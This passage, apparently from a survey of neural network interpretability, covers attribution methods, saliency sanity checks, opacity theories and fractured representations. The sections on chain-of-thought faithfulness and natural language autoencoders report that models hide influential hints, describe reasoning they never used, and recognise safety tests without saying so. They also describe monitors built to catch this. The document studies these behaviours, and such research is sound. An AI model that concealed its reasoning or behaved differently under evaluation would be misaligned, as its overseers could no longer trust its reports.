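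Shapley values, which come from economists' work on sharing the cost of joint projects, also use a baseline. The program changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones, one at a time, and records how much each change moves the output. An input's score is its average effect over every possible order. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! (10,000 factorial) orders, so programs can only sample them, while integrated gradients takes only 20 to 300 runs of the network. The mixtures of baseline and actual values may also look unlike anything in the network's training data.

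The two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output changes only when the second input to be switched from its baseline is switched, and each input comes second in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They offered proofs that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples to these claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplies new proofs based on different lists of properties.

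### Maps that survive random weights

A heat map that outlines the main object in a photograph may not show what the network has learned, since a simple edge detector also outlines the object without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, describes a test for this problem. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting near the output, and drew the maps again. Maps that depend on what the network has learned should change, but some barely did. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, among the methods whose maps barely changed. A second test checks whether a method produces different maps for a normal network and one trained on shuffled labels, as it should.

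Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that produces unusually crisp pictures. At each ReLU neuron, it passes the signal back only if the neuron is on and the signal is positive. In the lender's network, the signal that reaches neuron B is its outgoing weight, −1.9, so the method drops it. Neurons A and C then produce scores of 1.74 for income, −2.19 for debt and 0.33 for missed payments. According to these scores, a missed payment would help the applicant, but the true slope for missed payments is −2.71. Replacing all of neuron B's incoming weights with random numbers would leave the scores unchanged, although it could change the decision.

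Nie, Zhang and Patel analyzed the method mathematically in 2018 and concluded that it largely recovers parts of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. This explains why the maps are so sharp and why they persist when the network's weights are randomized.

The randomization test can also mislead when a picture contains only one object, because maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to recognize one or the other. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation can be useful on some tasks despite its flaw, and whether a method fails the test depends partly on the choice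 of pictures.

Other methods avoid the problem. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new rankings of pixels fell almost to zero as soon as the researchers randomized the last layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes in the maps of a newer image classifier, HiT. Integrated gradients also fixed the problem of flat slopes. But a method that passes all these tests can still be wrong, and researchers have no correct map to check it against.

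They can't easily test a map by deleting the highlighted pixels either. The network's confidence might fall because those pixels mattered or because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training data. Comparing the map with a hand-drawn box around the object doesn't work well, because the network may use the surroundings. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on.

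### What a score leaves out

A refused applicant would probably want to know whether lower debt would have changed the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that common scores can't be relied on to answer such questions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and that score each part separately when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. Without strong further assumptions about the training or the data, nobody can conclude that these scores predict changes in a moderately flexible model's output better than random guessing.

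The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, while another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness requires x to get a score of 1 for both functions, but raising x slightly from 2 would raise the first output and lower the second. Plain gradients would distinguish the two functions, though they failed on the earlier example. The lender can avoid the problem by rerunning the network with a lower debt, which answers this one question directly.

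Correlated inputs cause a different difficulty. Borrowers with heavy debt often miss payments, so one network may rely mostly on debt and another mostly on missed payments, while both predict equally well. A ranking that is accurate for the first network is then wrong for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair). Averaging over many networks makes a ranking more stable, but the result may not describe the one network the lender used to refuse the applicant.

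Even a perfect score would not be a reason, because separate scores for each input can't express that the output depends on the inputs together. In the exclusive-or network, when both inputs are on and the baseline has both off, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input a score of 0. The output is 0 in both cases, so there is no difference to divide between the inputs. But with both inputs on, the output is 0 because both are on, and switching either one off would change it to 1.

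Pixel scores also show which parts of an image mattered, but not what the network detected there. A map for the lipstick network described earlier might highlight the eyes, and a viewer would still have to guess whether the network had detected makeup, the shape of the eyes or something else. Scores for MYCIN's inputs could have shown that the gram stain mattered, but not the rule that connected it to a family of bacteria.

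Integrated gradients can't supply such a rule because its scores depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues want this because it gives any two networks that compute the same function identical scores. But a network that looked up sums in memory would then get the same scores as one that added angles on a clock, if their outputs agreed on every input.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

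Words can express rules, combinations and intermediate steps. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text can contain real steps of the computation, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the words that follow. It can also leave out things that affected the answer. A model can also describe steps it never took, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying a one.

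Researchers can test a chain of thought by altering it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. *Lie to Me* also reports that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

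Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for omissions in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and others were more troubling, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. For the troubling hints alone, the rates were 20 and 29 percent.

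On average, the explanations that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. Rewarding a model for correct answers on difficult tasks at first made its reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

The hints make this a good test because the researchers know what changed the answer. But the test covers only one kind of influence, and a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still contain other steps that the model used. Hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in ordinary use. For example, a model might give the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justify each with a different argument. Reasoning models did better than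 others on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

Studies in 2026 found that some of the newest models can do more of their computation without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less of it, as Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

### Translating activity into words

If a model doesn't write down what influenced it, researchers can try to translate its internal activity into text. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs also describe this activity, but their outputs are complex and need interpretation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool that outputs ordinary English, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

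The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers in one layer's residual stream at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the numbers. If h is the original list and h′ the reconstruction, training reduces

L = average of ‖h − h′‖²

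which is the squared distance between the two lists. The reconstructor learns this by backpropagation. The verbalizer can't, because the error has no slope with respect to a choice of words. It learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several texts for the same activity, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The verbalizer needs initial training because an untrained copy produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained both parts on these lists. After this training, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activity. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

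The texts can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

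Another use is to look for signs that a model has recognized a safety test, since it may behave differently when it does. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations contained such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

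### Checking the translations

Nobody has a correct translation to compare with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect checks. In one, they edited a translation and measured the effect on the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet from the earlier work on planned rhymes, and the translation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the rabbit in the translation corresponded to something the model used.

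They also checked the translations' statements about the input against the original text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Statements about the model's own thinking are harder to check, and it isn't known whether they are false as often.

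Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A text can contain enough information to identify an activity pattern and still describe it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "poem" whenever the activity concerned loans and "loan" whenever it concerned poems, the reconstructor could learn the swap, and the reconstructions would be just as good as before.

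The summaries used at the start of training make a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions. This is evidence against a secret code in the wording, but the texts could still contain consistent errors, because a paraphrase of a false statement is also false.

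Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool, found that its texts identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activity better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that researchers treat good reconstruction as a test of faithfulness, although the training goal doesn't require the text to be faithful.

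In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested translations of the activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against known answers. In one set of tests, the model had to work out an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written, from a text. It was usually more accurate when it read translations of its own activity than when it read the text itself. So the translations contained information that the model had picked up but couldn't report when asked.

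Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that comes closer to measuring whether the translation can give the reason for an answer. The model saw 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then asked a second model to judge from the translation whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not afterward, and better versions of the tool did not raise them either. The activity may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square, in which case even a perfect translation could not show that the square caused the mistake.

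More training can make translations less useful. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell after the early rounds, while the reconstructions kept improving. In a short final stage of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones, which made the translations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the translations became vague and full of hedges.

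These tools also describe activity at particular points but don't trace how one step leads to the next. The verbalizer is itself an opaque network, so researchers can't tell which part of the activity led to a given sentence, or whether the verbalizer added an inference of its own.

In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activity into text was making practical progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. A monitor that sometimes describes the activity wrongly can still be useful if investigators check its warnings by other means, as they did when they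 found the training examples behind the Russian answers.

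## Is the opacity due to size, depth or the way networks learn?

Engineers can use heat maps and translations without knowing why a network is opaque, but to remove the opacity they need to know its cause. Smaller networks should be readable if size is the cause, but shrinking networks won't help if the cause is the way they learn. Many writers name several causes. Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, cites the high complexity of AI systems and the fact that people train them instead of programming them. Duede and Davey cite the huge number of dimensions, nonlinearity, and the partly random, error-driven way training sets the weights.

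In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) introduced the distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity and looked for the causes of each.

### Five suspects and one test

Søgaard starts with a model that people can already read, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough to cause opacity, though other properties may be enough too. Removing a suspected cause from an opaque network would be a weaker test, because the network might stay opaque for another reason.

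He starts with a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. The classifier combines a separate probability for each piece of evidence, such as how often the word "good" appears in positive reviews. These models have some of the five properties, so those properties don't cause opacity by themselves.

| Property | Test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
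|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or Naive Bayes model with millions of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes model, which already uses probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small tree, which is already nonlinear | No | No |
| Undefined hidden variables | A small tree with a question about a compound quantity | No | No |
| Incremental training | A simple model trained on a few examples at a time | No | Yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

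Søgaard uses film reviews to show that size alone can make a model's verdicts hard to explain. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and "these four outweigh those two" roughly explains the verdict. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter grows until nobody can keep them all in mind. Size doesn't cause training-opacity, though, because an analyst can still calculate any one of a million probabilities by counting words in the training data.

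Income tax is nonlinear, because the rate changes at a threshold, but people can work it out. Søgaard also gives an example with two thresholds in sequence. The first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second step turns the result, r, into 4r + 3 if r is above 15. The final output is x if x is at most 15, 4x + 3 if x is above 15 but at most 30, and 12x + 19 if x is above 30. Longer chains are harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes this to size.

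He responds similarly to philosophers who blame the opacity on hidden neurons' lack of inherent meaning. Mass is the product of volume and density, yet a small decision tree with a question about mass is still readable. If a compound of many inputs is hard to understand, the problem is again the number of inputs.

Incremental training makes even a network with two weights training-opaque. Thousands of examples may change each weight, and engineers usually don't record the order of the examples. Stein and Raidl, who describe training as a complex system, agree that order matters and add other causes. Søgaard makes an exception for methods such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time but produces the same tree in any order. For an ordinary network with n weights and m batches of examples, he estimates that a full history would cover at least m × n² interactions, or 10^18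 if there are a million of each.

### A million endings and a billion routes

Whether size also hides the reasons for one output is a separate matter, as two counts that aren't in Søgaard's paper show.

The 20-level decision tree mentioned earlier is inference-opaque because nobody could survey its million endings. But each decision uses only 20 of the tree's questions, and if those questions are intelligible, their answers form a chain of reasons for the decision.

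A network with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each is about as large as the tree. The tree stores roughly two million numbers (a threshold for each question and an answer for each ending), and the network has two million weights between its hidden layers. But a signal from one input can pass through any neuron in each hidden layer, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, routes from one input to one output.

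This number exaggerates the difficulty. A route through ReLU neurons is open only if every neuron on it is on, so if half of each layer is on, 125 million routes are open. If only 80 neurons in each layer mattered, roughly the share in Goodfire's sparsity test, there would be 512,000 routes. Without nonlinear functions, all billion routes would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the number of routes doesn't by itself make a network unreadable. With ReLU, different inputs open different routes, so no single weighted sum covers every applicant.

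How hard a single output is to explain therefore depends less on the model's total number of parameters than on how many parts the output depends on at once, and whether a person can consider those parts separately. Søgaard's film reviews fit this reading, because the explanation becomes hard to follow when more words count toward the verdict, not when the model stores more probabilities. A model with a million-word vocabulary could still have a readable explanation for its verdict on a six-word review.

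Søgaard anticipates the objection that the five properties make networks opaque only in combination. He replies that many networks lack some of them, since some have no nonlinear functions and others use only binary weights. All relevant networks are large, have undefined hidden variables and learn incrementally, but these properties also occur together in other systems, such as online random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and update them as data arrive. Small forests of this kind are readable, so undefined variables and incremental training don't cause inference-opacity, even together. Søgaard also found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

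Søgaard's reply doesn't cover the billion-route network's combination of size, dense connections and nonlinearity. He grants that dense connections make networks more complex, but he doesn't test density separately. Testing one property at a time can also miss a joint effect, just as neither input to exclusive or predicts the output on its own. A large tree is nonlinear, but it isn't dense, so it has a short path to follow. Each weight in a large linear model means the same thing for every input, even though the model is dense. The billion-route network has neither a short path nor weights with a fixed meaning.

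### Is the difference one of kind?

Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that deep networks are opaque in a different way from large linear models. He calls a system tractable if its operations can be computed exactly, intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part, and fathomable if a person can grasp it all at once. A small linear model has all three properties, and a very large one is intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks are only tractable, because nobody can disentangle the effects of inputs that interact in so many ways.

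Søgaard objects that nonlinear rules can be easy to grasp. One of his examples returns "confident" if the probability from a small Naive Bayes model is above 0.8 or below 0.2. He adds that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, so if networks can't be inspected, trees can't be either.

These objections count against using linearity to separate intelligible models from opaque ones. Zerilli himself doesn't apply that test strictly, since he counts random forests as intelligible. But his point about interactions still holds. Even in the lender's small network, the effect of debt depends on the applicant's income, so an analyst can't assess debt on its own.

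Translating a network into a decision tree can also make it much larger. Suppose we extend exclusive or to 20 inputs, so that the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree has to test every input and needs 2^20 endings, more than a million. A network can do the task with 20 hidden neurons, and a person can state the rule in one sentence. The number of parameters therefore depends partly on the form in which the rule is written.

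Depth can have the opposite effect and produce complicated behavior from few parts. Between 0 and 1, two neurons can compute

2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each time another layer repeats this step, the number of straight pieces in the graph doubles. After 20 layers there are more than a million pieces, though the network has only 40 hidden neurons. Anyone can follow one input through the 20 steps, as in the tree, but it is very hard to guess where an input will end up without doing the steps. Depth alone thus mainly obstructs a general grasp of the network. The reasons for one output become hard to follow when the layers are also wide and densely connected.

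Even a very long computation can be transparent if it follows a procedure that people understand. Duede and Davey's example is the four-color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. In 1977, Appel and Haken proved it with a program that checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month. No mathematician could repeat the work by hand, but the programmers could say at any moment which case the machine was checking and how. If a trained network judged the same cases in a minute, the programmers might know which case it was judging but not how it reached its judgment.

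So the relevant size is closer to the length of the shortest faithful description than to the number of parameters. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarizing a book, where a shorter summary leaves out more, and his proposed remedy is to find the best balance between a description's errors and its length. Researchers can often prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network with a million.

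### Following one run and knowing the rule

A readable path doesn't make a readable system. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a program may have one path that anyone can trace, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest remains obscure. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, in the form of high-level rules.
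- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

Each kind of transparency can exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. An engineer can trace every neuron's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency.

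Her account also shows that opacity can arise without learning. Climate scientists build large models from many smaller ones and add local fixes, called kludges, that make the whole model work but have no basis in theory. People wrote every line of these programs, but over time the fixes can obscure which algorithm a program carries out. When people train a network, they don't even start with an algorithm that the finished network is supposed to follow.

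### Visible numbers without names

Søgaard's comparison with mass works because physicists have a name for mass and laws that use it. The lender's neuron C combines only three inputs but has no such name, so size can't be what makes it hard to understand. The lender's network is transparent by Søgaard's definition, but its steps aren't intelligible.

This is the missing translation that Duede described. In a later paper, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that nobody has good grounds for a general belief that individual neurons and weights stand for individual aspects of the world. He compares networks with highly idealized models in physics, such as a simulation of flowing liquids on a grid. The simulation can reproduce the overall flow, but anyone who took its grid for the structure of a real liquid would draw false conclusions.

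Interventions on particular features and the neuron audits of 2026 have since weakened this comparison by suggesting that many neurons in some networks do correspond to things people can name. But Duede's warning still applies to neurons that nobody has tested. Duede (2022) also argues that opacity need not matter in scientific discovery, because scientists can take an idea from a network and justify it by other means. A lender that simply follows its network's output doesn't do this.

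Boge, a philosopher whose views Søgaard discusses, goes further and treats what a network has learned as opaque in its own right. He argues that researchers can work out what a network has learned without knowing how it changes in response to data, and vice versa. In one of his examples, physicists removed information about a particle's mass from simulated data, and a network could no longer tell collisions that had produced the particle from those that hadn't. This showed that the network relied on mass, though the physicists hadn't studied how its weights had changed during training.

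They could run this test because they had simulated the data and knew which quantities to remove. Boge worries that a network might find a pattern in real data by using a quantity that nobody yet has a concept for. A smaller network wouldn't solve that problem. Søgaard disputes Boge's further claim that this opacity is unique to deep networks, since people also describe other methods, such as kernel machines, as opaque. The recursive feature machines described earlier support Søgaard's view, because they learn which properties matter without hidden layers or backpropagation.

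### When no single part stores a belief

Philosophers raised a related problem when networks were tiny. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) start from the everyday view that people have separate beliefs, each of which may or may not contribute to a particular conclusion. In their example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and returned by the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

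They then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It learned them all by backpropagation and also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not seen. But no part of the network stored any one statement, because each weight helped with many statements and each judgment used many weights. When they trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part held the new statement. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored belief caused such a network's output.

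The network has only 73 weights and biases, so the difficulty can't come from size. Their wider conclusion was that if human memory works this way, then beliefs as common sense understands them don't exist, just as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning, doesn't exist. They did not argue that human memory does work this way.

One reply is that the network may store its statements separately in a code nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, and an expert can still delete that sentence without deleting the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that such a code was likely to exist.

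Later experiments support part of this reply. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, so a distributed pattern can act as a separate cause of one output. A step in a chain of reasons has to do the same. This result is weaker evidence about stored beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the idea that beliefs are patterns of activity, because such patterns come and go, while people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. They also considered whether beliefs could be the network's lasting tendencies to produce these patterns, but argued that such tendencies can't act independently of one another.

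*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) presented a counterexample, a model that stores representations in the same neurons and connections without activating them all at once. Ramsey replied that the parts of the model that acted separately weren't truly distributed. Other philosophers deny that common sense makes any claim about how the brain stores beliefs. One such view is that having a belief means behaving in certain ways, so a network without separate stored parts wouldn't show that beliefs don't exist. This may defend the existence of beliefs, but it doesn't explain to a refused applicant what steps led to the refusal.

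### Doctors and networks

A lender could also replace the network with a loan officer, whose decisions might be no easier to explain. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric, who has bushy eyebrows, describes shallow breathing at night, she diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her, but Mary may not know whether they did. Psychologists and philosophers have ample evidence that people's reports about their own thinking can be wrong. Mary may also have forgotten the patients from whom she learned the association.

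Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, because engineers can print every calculation behind an output and could, in principle, record the whole training history, while nobody can do either for a person. Zerilli groups people with deep networks as systems that nobody can inspect part by part. He notes that judges and officials still justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and thinks similar explanations of automated decisions are often good enough if they also match how the system behaves.

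That last condition matters because a plausible reason from a person or a network can be false. Like Mary, Claude 3.5 Haiku can give the textbook account of a process that went differently, as it did when it described carrying a one. But a network's reason is easier to check, because an engineer can rerun the network from the same starting state, whereas Mary can't examine Eric a second time as if she had never met him. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph and a list of symptoms, an engineer could change only the eyebrows in the photograph and see whether the diagnosis changed.

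## Would another way of training produce networks that can be read?

If gradient descent makes networks hard to read, a network that produces the same outputs but was trained another way should be easier to read. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture. People evolved one by choosing pictures they liked, and the other was trained with gradient descent to draw the same picture.

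### One skull, two networks

The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network drew each image, taking the position of each pixel (two coordinates and the distance from the center) as input and giving the pixel's color as output. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favorites, and the program made new images by randomly changing and combining the networks that had drawn the favorites. The networks started small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection. Visitors picked whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

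Kumar and colleagues then built a fully connected network large enough to contain the evolved one. They gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent on the colors of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, it produced a skull that looked the same as the evolved network's.

Because the only inputs are positions, each hidden neuron's activity also forms a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical in an early layer and stay that way. Some neurons respond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

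Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's features fractured and entangled. Features are fractured when separate mechanisms handle a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face. They are entangled when one mechanism affects things that should vary independently.

The function y = |x|, whose graph is a V, makes fracture easy to see. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it as their simplest test case. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

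y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x)

If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give identical outputs. Raising k to 1.5 steepens both arms of the V, which stays symmetrical. Raising a to 1.5 steepens only the right arm. The first network stores the symmetry once, while in the second it depends on two separate weights happening to be equal.

Kumar and colleagues did the same with the skulls, changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight just distorted the picture. With an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side, but in the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. The paper shows selected examples, but the researchers published the results for every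 weight.

They also checked whether the trained network had an order that was not visible in individual neurons, as can happen when a network spreads its features over many neurons. Plotting the main patterns across neurons made the pictures only slightly tidier. Changing many weights at once in random directions still distorted the trained network's skull image, while the evolved network's image changed in meaningful ways. Networks that used only ReLU functions were fractured too.

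The evolved networks do better on the weight test, however. Picbreeder's visitors chose among randomly altered offspring, so a network whose alterations made good pictures was more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent changed the weights only to match the target more closely.

### From skulls to language models

The trained skull network learned from every input it would ever receive, and all of them came from one picture, so representing the symmetry once would not have lowered its loss. A language model has to continue text it wasn't trained on, and its training data contain many examples of addition. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether its features become unified, but they haven't done this.

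Their evidence about language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for different objects. GPT-4 answers correctly whatever the objects are, but that doesn't show whether it has one mechanism for adding or just more of them than GPT-3.

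Studies of models' internal features give evidence both for and against fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite the separate paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture. But Claude 3 Sonnet has features that respond to the same concept in several languages, a kind of reuse that a fractured network would lack. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) note that language models represent the days of the week and counting in an orderly way. They also note that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have better representations of subjects with plenty of training data.

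Fracture can matter even when the outputs are right. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on one part of the input, such as the right arm of the V, first toward a slightly different slope and then back. Then they checked the part they had left out. Networks with unified features, which they had built by hand or taken from Picbreeder, kept the old pattern much better than ordinary trained networks. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent could break the symmetry in the unified networks too.

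### Same algorithm, different conditions

The evolved network in the skull experiment had a different learning method, a different history and no fixed target, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of them. When the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people making the selections, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Larger networks aren't necessarily fractured, but this result suggests that a fixed target can cause problems even without gradient descent.

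Gradient descent can also produce more orderly features under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved skull network's pattern of connections, randomized its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting features were symmetrical, though the network never fully recovered the evolved solution. They also started from an ordinary trained network, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly.

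To measure this, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed a skull. With the same number of weights left, three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three test images, while their own method always scored above zero. So it matters which connections remain as well as how many. Scores also fell quickly when the network had more or fewer layers than the best number for that image. The measure is rough, since a weight that did nothing would also pass.

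Sheppard and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the loss:

total loss = error on the task + λ × error of the second network

The second network is an autoencoder that compresses each neuron's activity over all the pixels into two numbers and then reconstructs the activity from them. It reconstructs regular patterns more accurately than irregular ones, so the extra term penalizes neurons with irregular patterns. The constant λ starts at zero and rises after the main network has begun to learn the picture.

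With this loss, gradient descent produced butterfly networks whose neurons looked more symmetrical than those of an ordinary trained network, though the researchers judged the symmetry by eye. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

They also tested the idea on division with numbers that wrap around after 96, a task much like the clock addition described earlier. Here they applied the penalty to the network's attention. With weight decay, an ordinary network typically took 98,000 steps to solve problems it hadn't seen, and one with the penalty took 8,000. Without weight decay, the figures were 1,255,000 and 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the penalty failed to learn the task within the time allowed. Each step with the penalty takes more computation, because the second network has to train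 as well. Sheppard and colleagues caution that features people can't interpret aren't necessarily bad ones.

### Setting 999 weights in 1,000 to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of the routes a signal can take through a network. They trained small language models on Python code by ordinary gradient descent, but after every step they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

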